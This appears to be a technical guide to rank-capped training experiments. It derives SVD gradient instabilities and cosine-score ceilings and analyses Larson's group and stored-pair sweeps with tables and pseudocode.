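How easily a narrow layer trains depends on B. Todorov and Sabatelli prove that if the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors, plain gradient descent updates the combined map from features to h exactly as if the network had learned a k-dimensional layer directly. If W is the encoder's last weight matrix, the combined map is M = BᵀW. With G as the gradient with respect to M, a step of size η changes W by −ηBG and therefore changes M by −ηBᵀBG. When the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors, BᵀB is the identity,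 so M changes by −ηG. If B instead has 256 rows of independent standard Gaussian numbers, BᵀB is roughly 256 times the identity, so the change in M is roughly 256 times as large.

In their test on a simulated humanoid with k = 8, a fixed Gaussian B made the features grow rapidly and worsened performance, while the version with perpendicular columns trained reliably. Learning B was also unstable in some settings.

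### Why gradients through an SVD become unstable

The trouble with truncation comes from the singular vectors, which can turn very quickly when two singular values are close. Naumann (2025), in *Derivative of the truncated singular value and eigen decomposition*, derives the rate at which they turn. For a square real matrix Z = USVᵀ, a small change dZ satisfies

dZ = dU S Vᵀ + U dS Vᵀ + U S dVᵀ

Multiply on the left by Uᵀ and on the right by V. Write P for UᵀdZV, Ω for UᵀdU and Ψ for VᵀdV. The columns of U and V must stay perpendicular and keep length one, which forces Ωⱼᵢ = −Ωᵢⱼ and Ψⱼᵢ = −Ψᵢⱼ. The equation becomes

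P = ΩS + dS − SΨ

Since dS is diagonal, two different indices i and j give

Pᵢⱼ = sⱼΩᵢⱼ − sᵢΨᵢⱼ
Pⱼᵢ = −sᵢΩᵢⱼ + sⱼΨᵢⱼ

Multiplying the first line by sⱼ and the second by sᵢ, then adding them, removes Ψ:

Ωᵢⱼ = (sⱼPᵢⱼ + sᵢPⱼᵢ) / (sⱼ² − sᵢ²)

Ωᵢⱼ is the rate at which singular vector j turns towards singular vector i. Its denominator goes to zero as the two singular values approach each other. The singular values don't have this problem, because their changes are just the diagonal entries of P.

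For example, the matrix with rows (1.0001, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.0001 rotates the singular vectors by about 32°. This happens because the matrix maps a circle to an ellipse that is almost round, so a tiny change to the matrix can rotate the ellipse's longest axis a long way.

*Fast Differentiable SVD on GPU via Polar Decomposition* (Parkina, Tsyganov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on random 4,096×4,096 matrices, using a loss that depends directly on the singular vectors. The average size of the gradient was 66 when the gap between singular values was 1, about 690 at a gap of 0.001 and about 5,500 at 0.0001. At 0.00001, the standard formula returned NaN ("not a number"), which can make every weight updated with it unusable.

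A truncated state depends on its singular vectors only through the product of the kept parts, so some of these large terms cancel. *A Geometric Approach to Dynamical Model-Order Reduction* proves that rank-k truncation has a derivative whenever sₖ is larger than sₖ₊₁. The terms that can still grow large contain the factor sⱼ/(sᵢ − sⱼ), where sᵢ is a kept value and sⱼ a discarded one. Two equal values therefore cause no problem in exact arithmetic if both are kept or both are discarded.

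Software can still fail in this harmless case. If k = n, truncation returns Z itself, so its derivative is trivial. But a program that differentiates U and V separately computes huge terms that should cancel, and rounding errors can leave a large remainder. Parkina and colleagues describe the same loss of cancellation for the polar decomposition, a closely related matrix factorization.

Equal singular values on opposite sides of the cut are a problem even in exact arithmetic. With a rank cap of 1, truncating the matrix with rows (1.0001, 0) and (0, 1) keeps only the first axis. Swapping the two diagonal entries barely changes the matrix, but truncation then keeps only the second axis. No gradient formula can remove this jump in the output.

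Larson's group task makes such coincidences likely. The target has d singular values equal to 1 and two equal to 0. If the encoder's output before truncation is close to this target, a cap of d cuts between values near 1 and 0, where the factor is close to zero. A cap of d−1 cuts between two values near 1, and a cap of d+1 cuts between two values near 0. The factor can be large in both cases because it depends on the ratio of the two values. It is 99 for 1 and 0.99, and also for 0.001 and 0.00099. So the cap at d may be the easiest of the three to train for purely numerical reasons. The stored-pair task has the same pattern when the keys and values are at right angles, and Larson lost two of three runs in one such configuration to instability in the backward pass.

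### Ways to stabilise the gradient

Researchers who use SVDs inside networks have often met this problem. In *Robust Differentiable SVD*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers that use the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix to remove correlations between features. More than half of the training runs failed with 4×4 matrices, and every run failed with larger ones. Double precision helps to distinguish close values, but cannot help when they are equal. Clipping large gradients prevents overflow, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can worsen the result.

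They instead replace 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ), the corresponding factor for eigenvalues, with the first few terms of the series

(1/λᵢ)(1 + λⱼ/λᵢ + (λⱼ/λᵢ)² + …)

for λᵢ greater than λⱼ. This sum stays finite when the eigenvalues meet, but it underestimates the factor. In Parkina and colleagues' test, it gave a gradient of size 49 where the exact answer was 66, even at a gap of 1.

Parkina and colleagues replace 1/x, where x is the gap, with x/(x² + ε²). The two are almost equal when x is much larger than ε, and the replacement is zero when x is zero. With ε = 10⁻⁸, their gradient matched the exact gradient's size at large gaps and stayed finite where the standard formula returned NaN. But it still reached 5,500 at a gap of 0.0001, so an ε this small prevents invalid results but not very large gradients.

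A larger ε worked well when they compressed LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They truncated its activity with an SVD at every training step and learned how much rank each layer should keep. At the strongest compression, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.40 with ε = 1, 12.54 with ε = 0.1 and 13.25 with ε = 10, compared with 13.34 for the series method. Backpropagating through truncation is therefore possible in a fairly large model, although they learned only the layers' ranks and kept the model's weights fixed.

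For a rank sweep, it may be better to program the derivative of the truncated matrix directly. Its formula involves only gaps between kept and discarded singular values, so equal kept values no longer matter. The experimenter then only has to monitor the gap between the smallest kept value and the largest discarded one.

With truncation, one training step for the stored-pair task looks like this:

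```
keys, values = new_episode(K)
Z = encoder(keys, values)               # one n×n state
U, S, V = svd(Z)                        # largest values first
Zk = U[:, :k] @ diag(S[:k]) @ V[:, :k].T
output = Zk @ keys                      # one column per key
loss = mean(1 - cosine(output, values))
gradients = backpropagate(loss)         # through the truncation
if all_finite(gradients):
    update(encoder, gradients)
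else:
    skipped = skipped + 1               # report this count
record(S[k-1] - S[k])                   # gap at the cut, for k < n
```

The same truncation must stay in place during testing. The number of skipped steps matters because a run that skips many gets less training than the runs it is compared with.

### Capping weights or updates does not cap the state

Capping the rank of a weight matrix or its update is a different test from capping the rank of the state. Suppose a layer arranges its input as a 3×3 matrix X and computes the state Z = WX. Let W start as the identity and let X be invertible, so that Z has rank 3. Suppose training can only add a rank-1 update to W, such as the matrix with a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The new W has 2, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and is still invertible, so Z still has rank 3.

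The cap limits how W can change, but not how many dimensions Z can use. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune large models with less compute, limits updates this way. If the cap applies to each training step separately, it doesn't limit the rank of the total change. If W starts as all zeros, three rank-1 updates can each put a 1 in a different place on the diagonal and together produce the 3×3 identity.

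Capping the rank of W caps the rank of the state in this example, because the rank of WX is at most the rank of W. But that depends on how the layer builds Z. The GPT-2 model multiplies a vector by a weight matrix to get a list of 256 numbers, then folds the list into a 16×16 state. If that weight matrix had rank 1, every list would be a multiple of one fixed list. If the fixed list folded into the identity matrix, every non-zero state would have rank 16.

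## Choose a score that can detect one missing dimension

A proof that a task needs d dimensions is about solving the task exactly, but a trained network's answers always contain small errors, so an experimenter has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. Larson's threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.9, is loose. A vector with a cosine of 0.9 points about 26° away from the target and, even after the best rescaling, misses it by 44% of the target's length. A state with one dimension too few can sometimes score above 0.9 on every test item. To find out when this can happen, we need to know the ceiling, which is the best score any state of rank k could reach.

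### The ceiling for the group task

In the group task, the score compares two whole matrices, the state M and the target T. Let ⟨M, T⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries, and let ‖M‖ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of M's squared singular values. Then

cos(M, T) = ⟨M, T⟩ / (‖M‖ ‖T‖)

The target has d singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so ‖T‖ = √d. Suppose M has rank k, with k no larger than d, and singular values s₁ to s_k. Larson derives the ceiling in two steps:

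1. Von Neumann's trace inequality says that ⟨M, T⟩ is at most the sum of the products of the two matrices' singular values, paired from largest to smallest. Since T's are all 1, ⟨M, T⟩ ≤ s₁ + … + s_k.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the sum of k numbers is at most √k times the square root of the sum of their squares. So s₁ + … + s_k ≤ √k ‖M‖.

Dividing by ‖M‖ √d gives

cos(M, T) ≤ √(k/d)

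The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves the first step by writing ⟨M, T⟩ as a weighted sum of products of the singular values of M and T. The weights come from the entries of two orthogonal matrices. The squared entries in each row and column of an orthogonal matrix add up to 1, so no choice of weights can give a larger sum than pairing the largest singular value of M with the largest of T, the second with the second, and so on.

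A state reaches the ceiling when it copies the target in k directions and leaves out the other d−k. For example, let the target T be the 3×3 identity matrix and the state M be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. Then ⟨M, T⟩ is 2, the norms of M and T are √2 and √3, and the cosine is 2/√6 = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. The table gives the ceiling for a state one dimension short and the cosines that Larson's capped models reached.

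| d | Ceiling at rank d−1 | Can any word pass 0.9? | Group tested | Observed cosine, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | no | S3 | 86.3% |
| 3 | 0.816 | no | S4, A5 | 91.2%, 94.9% |
| 4 | 0.866 | no | S5 | 87.9% |
| 5 | 0.894 | no | A6 | 93.5% |
| 6 | 0.913 | yes | none | |
| 7 | 0.926 | yes | none | |
| 8 | 0.935 | yes | none | |

At rank d−1, a score of zero is guaranteed for A6 by a margin of only 0.006, and it is no longer guaranteed at six dimensions. For example, if a network had to output the 6×6 matrices that permute seven coordinates summing to zero, a well-trained state of rank 5 could pass on every word. In general, a threshold τ guarantees a zero at rank d−1 only if d is less than 1/(1 − τ²), so a threshold of 0.9 works up to d = 5, 0.95 up to d = 10, and 0.99 up to d = 50.

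The observed cosines are more informative than the zeros. They averaged 91% of the ceiling, which Larson takes as evidence that training under the cap was close to optimal. They also show that the capped models used every direction they had. For A6, the observed cosine was about 0.836, and a rank-3 state could not have exceeded √(3/5), or about 0.775, so at least some of the states must have used all four directions.

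The threshold also makes the change between d−1 and d look more abrupt than it is. For A6, raising the cap from 4 to 5 lifts the best possible cosine from 0.894 to 1, while the best possible recovery goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect in claims that larger models suddenly gain abilities, where a threshold can make a smooth improvement look like a jump. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) concludes that such a jump is evidence about the metric and the point where the score crosses the threshold. So a sharp step in recovery is not evidence that the cosine also changed sharply.

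The ceiling is higher when the target's singular values are unequal. *Analytic Maximal Violation of Extended MABK Inequalities for Generalized GHZ States* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two inequalities to bound how strongly measurements on entangled particles can be correlated. One of the matrices has rank at most 2, so the bound depends only on the two largest singular values of the other. By the same argument, the ceiling on a cosine score is the square root of the fraction of the target's summed squared singular values that comes from the k largest.

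For a target with singular values 1, 1 and 0.1, a rank-2 state can score √(2/2.01), or about 0.998, so almost no practical threshold would detect the missing third dimension. A missing dimension is easiest to detect when the singular values are equal, because the smallest of d squared values is at most 1/d of their total. The table therefore gives the lowest possible ceiling at rank d−1 for any target of rank d.

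### Stored pairs can share the error

In the stored-pair task, each pair is scored separately, so a state with too few dimensions can spread its error across the pairs in different ways. Larson does not derive a ceiling for this case, and the following calculation is this reference's own. It assumes the K values are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are at right angles to each other.

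A state of rank k sends every key into the same k-dimensional space. Let P be the projection onto that space. Of all the directions in the space, Pvⱼ comes closest to the value vⱼ, so the cosine cⱼ for that pair is at most the length of Pvⱼ. The squared lengths of the projections of orthonormal vectors onto a k-dimensional space add up to at most k. If no cosine is negative, it follows that

c₁² + c₂² + … + c_K² ≤ k

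By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean cosine is then at most √(k/K), and negative cosines only lower the mean. The formula is the same as for the group task, but here it limits the average over the pairs, so individual pairs can exceed it.

With K = 4 and k = 3, the state could store three pairs exactly and lose the fourth, or spread the error equally by removing the direction of v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ from every value. Spreading the error removes a quarter of each value's squared length, so the cosine between each original value and what remains of it is √(3/4).

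| Use of three dimensions | Cosines of the four pairs | Mean cosine | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store three pairs exactly | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Share the error equally | 0.866 each | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0 |

Equal sharing has the lower loss, so training tends towards it even though it recovers nothing at the 0.9 threshold. This probably explains why Larson's four-pair models recover almost nothing at rank 3. The theorem alone allows recovery of up to 0.75, so this result, unlike the zeros in the group task, depends on which solution has the lower loss. A loss that rewarded the number of pairs above 0.9 could well have produced 0.75.

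A failed training run would also give a recovery near zero. A mean cosine close to 0.866 would rule this out, but the sweep's archived results contain only one recovery value per setting.

The calculation also depends on the values being orthonormal. If two values of length one have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.949 with both, so a state of rank 1 could recover two pairs. For two orthonormal values, the halfway direction has a cosine of 0.707 with both. Larson lists Gaussian, normalised and orthonormal vectors as options but does not say which the four-pair sweep used. Orthonormal values are better for this test because they give a ceiling that is known in advance and as low as possible.

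Equal sharing is possible for every k up to K. *The fundamentals of Spectral Tetris frame constructions* (2014) shows that for any such k, there are K vectors of equal length in k dimensions whose outer products add up to the identity. These vectors are the projections of K orthonormal vectors. For k = 2 and K = 3, they are three arrows in a plane, 120° apart.

Every pair then has a cosine of √(k/K), which passes 0.9 once k/K exceeds 0.81. This happens at k = 7 with eight pairs and at k = 10 with twelve. A model with two dimensions too few could therefore still recover all twelve pairs, and an experimenter who expected the step at 12 might conclude that the theorem was wrong or that information was bypassing the state.

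### A rank-7 state that recovered eight pairs

This happened in one of Larson's runs. The state Z was a 16×16 matrix that had to store eight key-value pairs with its rank capped at 7. The keys were eight orthonormal vectors arranged in a cycle, and each key's value was the next vector in the cycle. Each value was therefore also a key, so applying Z to a vector h times should move it h places around the cycle. Training used one, two and three applications.

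After one application, the mean cosine was 0.930 and Larson measured a recovery of 0.996. The mean cosine cannot exceed √(7/8), or about 0.935, so training had reached a nearly optimal compromise. Storing seven pairs and losing the eighth would have given a mean of only 0.875.

Only one of the three seeds in this configuration converged. That run shows that a rank-7 state can pass the threshold, but it is little evidence of how often training produces such a state.

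Repeated application made the shortfall visible. Larson also calculated the expected mean cosine using only the part of Z that acts among the eight vectors.

| Applications | Mean cosine | Predicted cosine | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| 7 | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.881 |
| 21 | 0.821 | 0.754 | 0.060 |

Between 1 and 21 applications, the mean cosine fell by only 0.11, but recovery fell by 0.94 because most of the cosines started just above the threshold and ended just below it. The prediction was accurate to within 0.008 up to seven applications, which suggests that the loss came mainly from how Z treats the eight vectors themselves. Small imbalances are enough to cause it. If Z shrinks one direction by 3% relative to the others with each application, that direction has about half its proper relative size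 after 21 applications.

The state can avoid this decay even with a cap of 7. Suppose it moves every vector one place round the cycle but discards the direction of their sum. Moving all eight vectors leaves their sum unchanged, so the missing direction never mixes with the others. Each vector keeps a cosine of 0.935 after any number of applications, and recovery stays at 1.

Recovery can also decay without a rank cap. In four of Larson's five unconstrained seeds, recovery stayed at or above 0.9996 at every depth, but in the fifth it fell from 0.93 after one application to 0.16 after seven and 0.0001 after 21. Repeated application is therefore useful for testing how errors accumulate, but it can't establish whether they come from a missing dimension.

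### The criterion for refuting the claim

Before training, Larson recorded which results would count against the experimental conclusions. One was that a model capped at rank K−1 reaches at least 0.9 times the recovery of the converged unconstrained model at several combinations of state size and K. The paper describes this criterion as still open and notes that it concerns measured recovery, not the algebraic requirement for exact recall.

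The criterion doesn't specify the number of applications, and at one setting this changes whether the rank-7 run meets it. After one application, the run already meets the criterion, since its recovery of 0.996 is well above 0.9 times the unconstrained recovery of about 1. It also does after five applications, but not after seven.

For orthonormal values, whether a model can meet the criterion depends largely on K:

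- With five pairs or fewer, a state of rank K−1 can recover at most a fraction (K−1)/K of them, which is 0.8 at best. It cannot meet the criterion if the unconstrained model recovers more than about 89%.
- From six pairs upwards, equal sharing can recover everything, so a well-trained capped model should meet it.
- From ten pairs upwards, a capped model can meet it without sharing, by storing all but one pair exactly. A stricter cosine threshold would not prevent this.

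Meeting the criterion would show that recovery at 0.9 does not need rank K in those settings. That result is expected given the ceiling and would not contradict the theorem. A criterion for the model capped at rank K would be more informative, because that model's success depends on training. If it repeatedly fell short of the anchor on a score that rank K−1 cannot satisfy, that would be evidence against the claim that training can find and use a state of the minimum size.

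### Scores that remain sensitive

For stored pairs, one remedy is to score whole episodes, counting an episode as a success only if the cosine for every one of the K pairs exceeds a threshold set above √((K−1)/K). A state of rank K−1 can never succeed, because its squared cosines add up to at most K−1 and success requires a larger sum. For eight orthonormal pairs, the threshold has to be above 0.935, so 0.97 would be reasonable if the anchor usually exceeds it.

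This score also penalizes ordinary errors more heavily. *Finite Certificates* (*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*) shows that if an answer has k independent parts, each correct with probability s, all k are correct with probability sᵏ. A model that recovers 97% of individual pairs would complete about 89% of four-pair episodes but only 61% of sixteen-pair episodes, so the comparison with the anchor still matters.

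Another remedy is to measure the worst direction instead of an average. In a state of rank K−1, some combination of the keys produces no output. For the shared solution with four pairs, that combination is k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + k₄. The state returns zero for this query instead of the correct answer, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄, which has length 2, so the query detects a defect that the four separate queries miss.

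In general, the error for the worst combination is the largest singular value of cZK_mat − V_mat, where c is the best-fitting scale. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that the best approximation of rank s leaves a worst-direction error equal to the target's next singular value. With orthonormal values, that error is at least 1 whenever the rank is below K, however large K is, but the average error shrinks as K grows. For K = 100, a state of rank 99 can reach a mean cosine of 0.995. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) reports a similar warning from Tropp that error bounds based on the Frobenius norm, which combines all directions, are "typically vacuous".

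The worst-direction error needs a companion score because it is 1 both for a state that lacks one dimension and for a state that stores nothing. The mean cosine distinguishes the two, and it is most informative when compared with the ceiling for each rank. Larson's uncapped 32×32 states, which stored eight pairs, had mean cosines of 0.877, 0.909 and 0.915 over three seeds. Larson notes that their effective rank was 91–97% of the target and that high effective rank does not ensure accurate recall. For orthonormal values, the three scores lie between the rank-6 ceiling of 0.866 and the rank-7 ceiling of 0.935, so the states used at least seven dimensions, but the scores give no evidence that the eighth improved recall.

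The same comparison can show that a model uses an extra dimension even when its score falls below the threshold. When Larson trained the S5 models for only 8,000 steps, the lowest validation cosine over words of two to five elements was 0.801 with a cap of 3 and 0.879 with a cap of 4. The second score is below the 0.9 threshold, but no state of rank 3 can exceed 0.866, so the model must have been using a fourth dimension.

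An experimenter can choose a threshold by calculating the ceiling at d−1 and then training a few anchors to see what cosines they reach. The threshold should lie between the two and stay fixed for the main runs. If the anchors barely exceed the ceiling, a higher threshold won't help until their training improves. Larson's group anchors recovered only 55–75% of words at 0.9 in the first seed, so raising the threshold to 0.95 could have left little recovery to compare. Each of those figures is based on 20 scored words, so one word changes recovery by 5 percentage points. Scoring several thousand words would take little compute with models this small and would let the experimenter plot recovery at every threshold from 0.9 to 0.999.

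No finite threshold establishes exact recovery, but longer training can provide evidence for it. In a model capped at d, the cosine can keep rising towards 1, while at d−1 it must level off at or below the ceiling. Near 1, the relative error √(1 − c²) is easier to read than the cosine c, because a cosine of 0.99 still leaves an error of 14%, and 0.999 leaves 4.5%.

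## Run the sweep and read the results

A sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in their rank cap (d−1, d, d+1 or none), each repeated with several seeds. The experimenter has to choose some rules before the first run, because someone who has seen the scores can easily pick the rule that gives the better answer.

### Decisions to make before training

The uncapped anchor should differ from the capped models only in the cap, with the same target, encoder and number of training steps. If the anchor trained for longer, any advantage from the extra training would look like harm caused by the cap.

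The experimenter also needs a threshold for how much recovery counts as success at rank d. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would be unfair if the uncapped model (the anchor) only reaches 0.65. In the group experiments, Larson set the threshold at 0.9 times the anchor's recovery, so an anchor at 0.65 gives a threshold of 0.585. Larson calculated it from the first seed's anchor and kept it fixed when judging the average over four seeds, so that the runs being judged could not change it.

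A capped model can pass a relative bar without learning the task if the anchor hasn't learned it either. For example, if the anchor recovers only 0.10 of the test items, a capped model passes with 0.09. Larson therefore added a separate convergence check, which requires the lowest validation cosine over words of two to five group elements to reach 0.92. No run at rank d−1 can pass this check, because the ceilings for the five groups are all below 0.92, so the experimenter has to compare the cosine with the ceiling instead.

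Three caps are enough only if the score distinguishes a cap of d−1 from a cap of d. If it doesn't, as with twelve orthonormal pairs and a threshold of 0.9, the experimenter has to raise the threshold or add lower caps.

### The stored-pair sweep

The clearest result in the stored-pair task comes from 8×8 states that hold four pairs. In the sweep Larson reports, recovery was at most 0.0004 with a rank cap of 3 or less and 0.97 with a cap of 4. By contrast, the logic questions in *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* have no proved rank requirement, and cutting the trained matrices from rank 16 to rank 1 changed accuracy on them by at most 0.6 percentage points.

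The jump at rank 4 matches the calculation for orthonormal values, in which a rank-3 state that spreads its error equally gives each pair a cosine of 0.866. The near-zero recovery at rank 3 also suggests that either Larson used orthonormal values or the models capped at 3 trained badly. Four independent random directions in eight dimensions overlap, and the weakest of their singular directions typically carries much less than a quarter of their total squared length. With values like these, a well-trained rank-3 state could drop that direction and still recover many of the pairs.

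The results for the 16×16 states were less tidy. Recovery again rose near K, but it sometimes fell as the cap increased further. When Larson repeated the sweep on a larger scale, recovery with twelve pairs climbed gradually and irregularly, without a clear step.

The ceiling roughly predicts a gradual rise for twelve orthonormal pairs. A pair passes the 0.9 threshold if its squared cosine exceeds 0.81. The squared cosines add up to at most k, so fewer than k/0.81 pairs can pass.

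| Cap | Cosine of each pair if all share the error equally | Pairs recovered by equal sharing | Upper limit on pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.816 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.866 | 0 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.913 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 | 0.957 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Real models fall somewhat short of these cosines. A shortfall of 2% pushes the cosine below 0.9 at rank 10, but at rank 11 it takes about 6%. If the state stores some pairs slightly better than others, some will cross the threshold at rank 10, others at 11 and the rest at 12. Four pairs don't show this spread, because even a perfect rank-3 state shared equally among them stays well below the threshold.

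Failed runs could produce the same gradual curve. The sweep's archive keeps one recovery value for each combination of state size, K and cap, and no results for individual seeds. If two of three models recover everything and the third recovers nothing because of an unstable gradient, the average is 0.67, the same as if each model had recovered eight of twelve pairs. Larson accepts that the archived values cannot distinguish a limit on what the state can represent from a numerical failure in training, and that the dips above K are ambiguous in the same way. The step at four pairs is large enough to be convincing despite this ambiguity, but the curve for twelve pairs is weak evidence about where the requirement lies.

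### The group sweep

Larson reports every seed for the group task. This sweep was a second attempt, after a first with a different target was inconclusive. Each group has four seeds at each cap and four anchors, for 80 runs in all. Training lasted 8,000 steps for S3, 20,000 for S4, A5 and S5, and 40,000 for A6.

After training, each model is given 50 new words. Larson uses 30 of them to find the overall scale and rotation that best align the model's states with the targets, then scores the other 20. Using separate words for fitting and scoring keeps the fit from inflating the score. Fitting only the scale gave very different results on these runs, so it matters that Larson chose between the two methods before training.

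The last four columns of the table are averages over four seeds.

| Group | First seed's anchor | Bar | Anchor | Cap d_min−1 | Cap d_min | Cap d_min+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.6375 | 0.000 | 0.5625 | 0.6625 |
| S4 | 0.650 | 0.585 | 0.6250 | 0.000 | 0.6875 | 0.7125 |
| A5 | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.6250 | 0.000 | 0.6500 | 0.6250 |
| S5 | 0.750 | 0.6075 | 0.6750 | 0.000 | 0.7000 | 0.6875 |
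| A6 | 0.650 | 0.585 | 0.6500 | 0.000 | 0.6750 | 0.6875 |

All five groups pass the threshold at d_min. The first S5 runs failed the convergence check, so Larson retrained that group for longer. Because there was no earlier anchor at the new length, the threshold for S5 is 0.9 times the average of all four anchors. Larson wrote down this rule before the new runs began.

### Why S3 is the weakest case

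In every group except S3, all four models capped at d_min reach 0.9 times the recovery of the anchor with the same seed. In S3, only two do. The S3 model from the first seed recovered 0.45, below the bar of 0.495. A rule, also fixed in advance, required more seeds whenever a result fell within 0.05 of the bar, and this result triggered it.

The capped models averaged 0.5625 over four seeds, well above the bar of 0.495. But that bar was set from the first seed's anchor, which happened to be the worst of the four. The anchors recovered 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.60 of their words, and a bar based on all of them would be 0.574. The capped models miss that by 0.011, which is less than one of the 80 words they were scored on. Even with the bar based only on the first anchor, S3 would have failed if that anchor had recovered 13 of its 20 words instead of 11, because the bar would have been 0.585.

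By contrast, A5's first anchor happened to tie for the best of the four, so its capped models cleared the fixed bar by only 0.02. They would have cleared a bar based on all four anchors by almost 0.09. Because the bar was fixed in advance, Larson could not choose whichever rule favored each group afterwards, but a bar based on 20 words was still imprecise. Training several anchors first, on seeds not used elsewhere in the sweep, would give a steadier bar that is still fixed in advance.

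Testing on few words also makes the error bars wide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows with simulated test results that the usual formula, which relies on a normal approximation, gives intervals that are too narrow when the test has few items. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation for proportions. For a model that recovers 13 words out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 43% to 82%.

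Pooling the four S3 models gives 45 words out of 80, with an interval from 45% to 67%. Both possible bars, 49.5% and 57.4%, lie inside it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the formula treats the 80 words as independent, but they come from only four trained models.

The S3 scores are also hard to trust because none of the four first-seed runs reached the 0.92 required by the convergence check. The anchor reached 0.914, and the models capped at 2 and 3 reached 0.900 and 0.903. S3 had the shortest training of any group, and Larson advises reading its result only as pointing in the expected direction.

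### The zero below d_min checks the experiment

None of the 20 runs at d_min−1 recovered any words. The ceiling guarantees this result however training goes, so we don't need statistics to establish it. Without the ceiling, zero out of 20 words would be weak evidence about any one model, because the Wilson interval still allows a true rate of up to 16%.

Results at this cap help check the experiment, because Larson decided beforehand that any recovery there would count as a sign of a leak. The cosine is a more sensitive test for leaks than recovery. In S3, any cosine above 0.707 indicates a fault, but a run counts as recovery only if its cosine is above 0.9.

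A collapsed model would also recover nothing, but the first-seed models reached 86–95% of their ceilings, so the same training procedure worked on both sides of the step.

### Success at d_min is the experimental finding

At d_min, the target is a state of the permitted rank, so a perfect solution exists. Comparing the result with the anchors shows whether training found a good solution.

Comparing runs with the same seed is more informative than comparing averages, because runs with the same seed tend to get similar scores. In A6, for example, one seed gave 0.85 for the anchor, 0.85 at d_min and 0.80 at d_min+1, while another gave 0.50, 0.55 and 0.55. This may be because runs with the same seed shared their test words. Across the 20 seed-matched pairs, the model capped at d_min scored higher than the anchor in nine, the same in seven and lower in four, three of which were in S3.

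Rank d_min was therefore sufficient for this encoder, trained for this many steps, to do about as well as it did without the cap. S4 and A5 both passed with a cap of 3 after the same 20,000 steps, so A5's larger size and non-solvability did not prevent training from using a three-dimensional state.

A capped model can outperform its anchor. In the first S4 seed, the model capped at 3 recovered 0.80 and the anchor 0.65. Larson suggests that the anchor has to learn to set its two spare dimensions to zero, while the cap leaves the other model with less of this to learn. In the remaining S4 seeds, the capped model did better once and tied twice, so the explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, an anchor is not an upper limit on what training can achieve, and a poorly trained anchor sets the bar too low, which the convergence check guards against.

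The runs at d_min+1 test whether one more dimension helps. Pooled over all groups and seeds, the anchors recovered 257 of 400 words, the models capped at d_min recovered 262, and those capped at d_min+1 recovered 270. The eight-word gain from the extra dimension gives little reason to think that training needed it. Recovery in S3 rose from 45 of 80 words to 53, and the changes in the other four groups cancel out. S3 may have needed the extra dimension because its training was short, or the gain may be noise.

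### Why recovery stops at about two thirds

A model that scores 0.55 to 0.70 is far from solving the task. The cap is unlikely to be the reason, since the anchors do no better. Skipped updates don't explain the low scores either, because Larson found none in the original 30 runs of this sweep.

All the S5 anchors and all the S5 models capped at 4 had a lowest validation cosine between 0.959 and 0.981 in the convergence check, but they recovered only 60% to 75% of the scored words. They probably fail on the longer words, because the check covers words of two to five elements, while the task uses words of one to eight, with every length equally likely. A model that recovered every word of up to five elements and none of the longer ones would average 5/8, or 0.625, which is close to most of the averages in the table.

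Larson doesn't break these scores down by word length, so this remains a guess, but it would be easy to check by scoring a few thousand words of each length. If the models handle short words almost perfectly, rank d_min is sufficient for accurate answers, and long words are a separate training problem. If they fail at random on words of every length, the sweep shows only that capped and uncapped models are equally unreliable.

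### A sweep without a prescribed target

Sarkar, Mukherjee and Sato (2026), in *Relational Composition as Parallel Transport*, point out that the dimension a model needs in Larson's group experiments is the rank of the target it must reproduce, and that Larson scored the models only at the lengths used in training. In their own experiments, they prescribe no target matrix. The state is a vector, each group element has a trainable matrix that rotates or reflects the state, and a readout picks the label of the product. They vary the width, which is the number of entries in the vector.

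They prove that if the readout scores each label by the cosine between the state and a vector for that label, the model needs a width of at least d_min to answer correctly on words of every length. This is consistent with the earlier code that identifies the elements of A5 with two numbers, because an encoder for that code could put each label anywhere on a circle. In this model, multiplying by the matrix for an element has to move the state from any starting label to the next one.

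Their test case is C3×A4, a group with 36 elements that combines the three rotations of a triangle with the twelve rotations of a tetrahedron. Its d_min is 5, but squaring the cosine before choosing the label lowers the required width to 4. At width 4, the matrices can move the state among 72 vectors, which form 36 opposite pairs, z and −z, one for each label. Squared cosines are the same for z and −z, so the readout gives both the same label. Ordinary cosines change sign, so the label that scores highest at z scores lowest at −z.

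A run counts as a success if the model makes no mistakes on 2,000 new words at each tested length up to 1,000. Sarkar and colleagues tried these two readouts in an exploratory round, then wrote down the criterion and new seeds before repeating the runs with the same code.

| Readout | Width | Exploratory successes | Successes in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 4 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Cosine | 5 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 24 |
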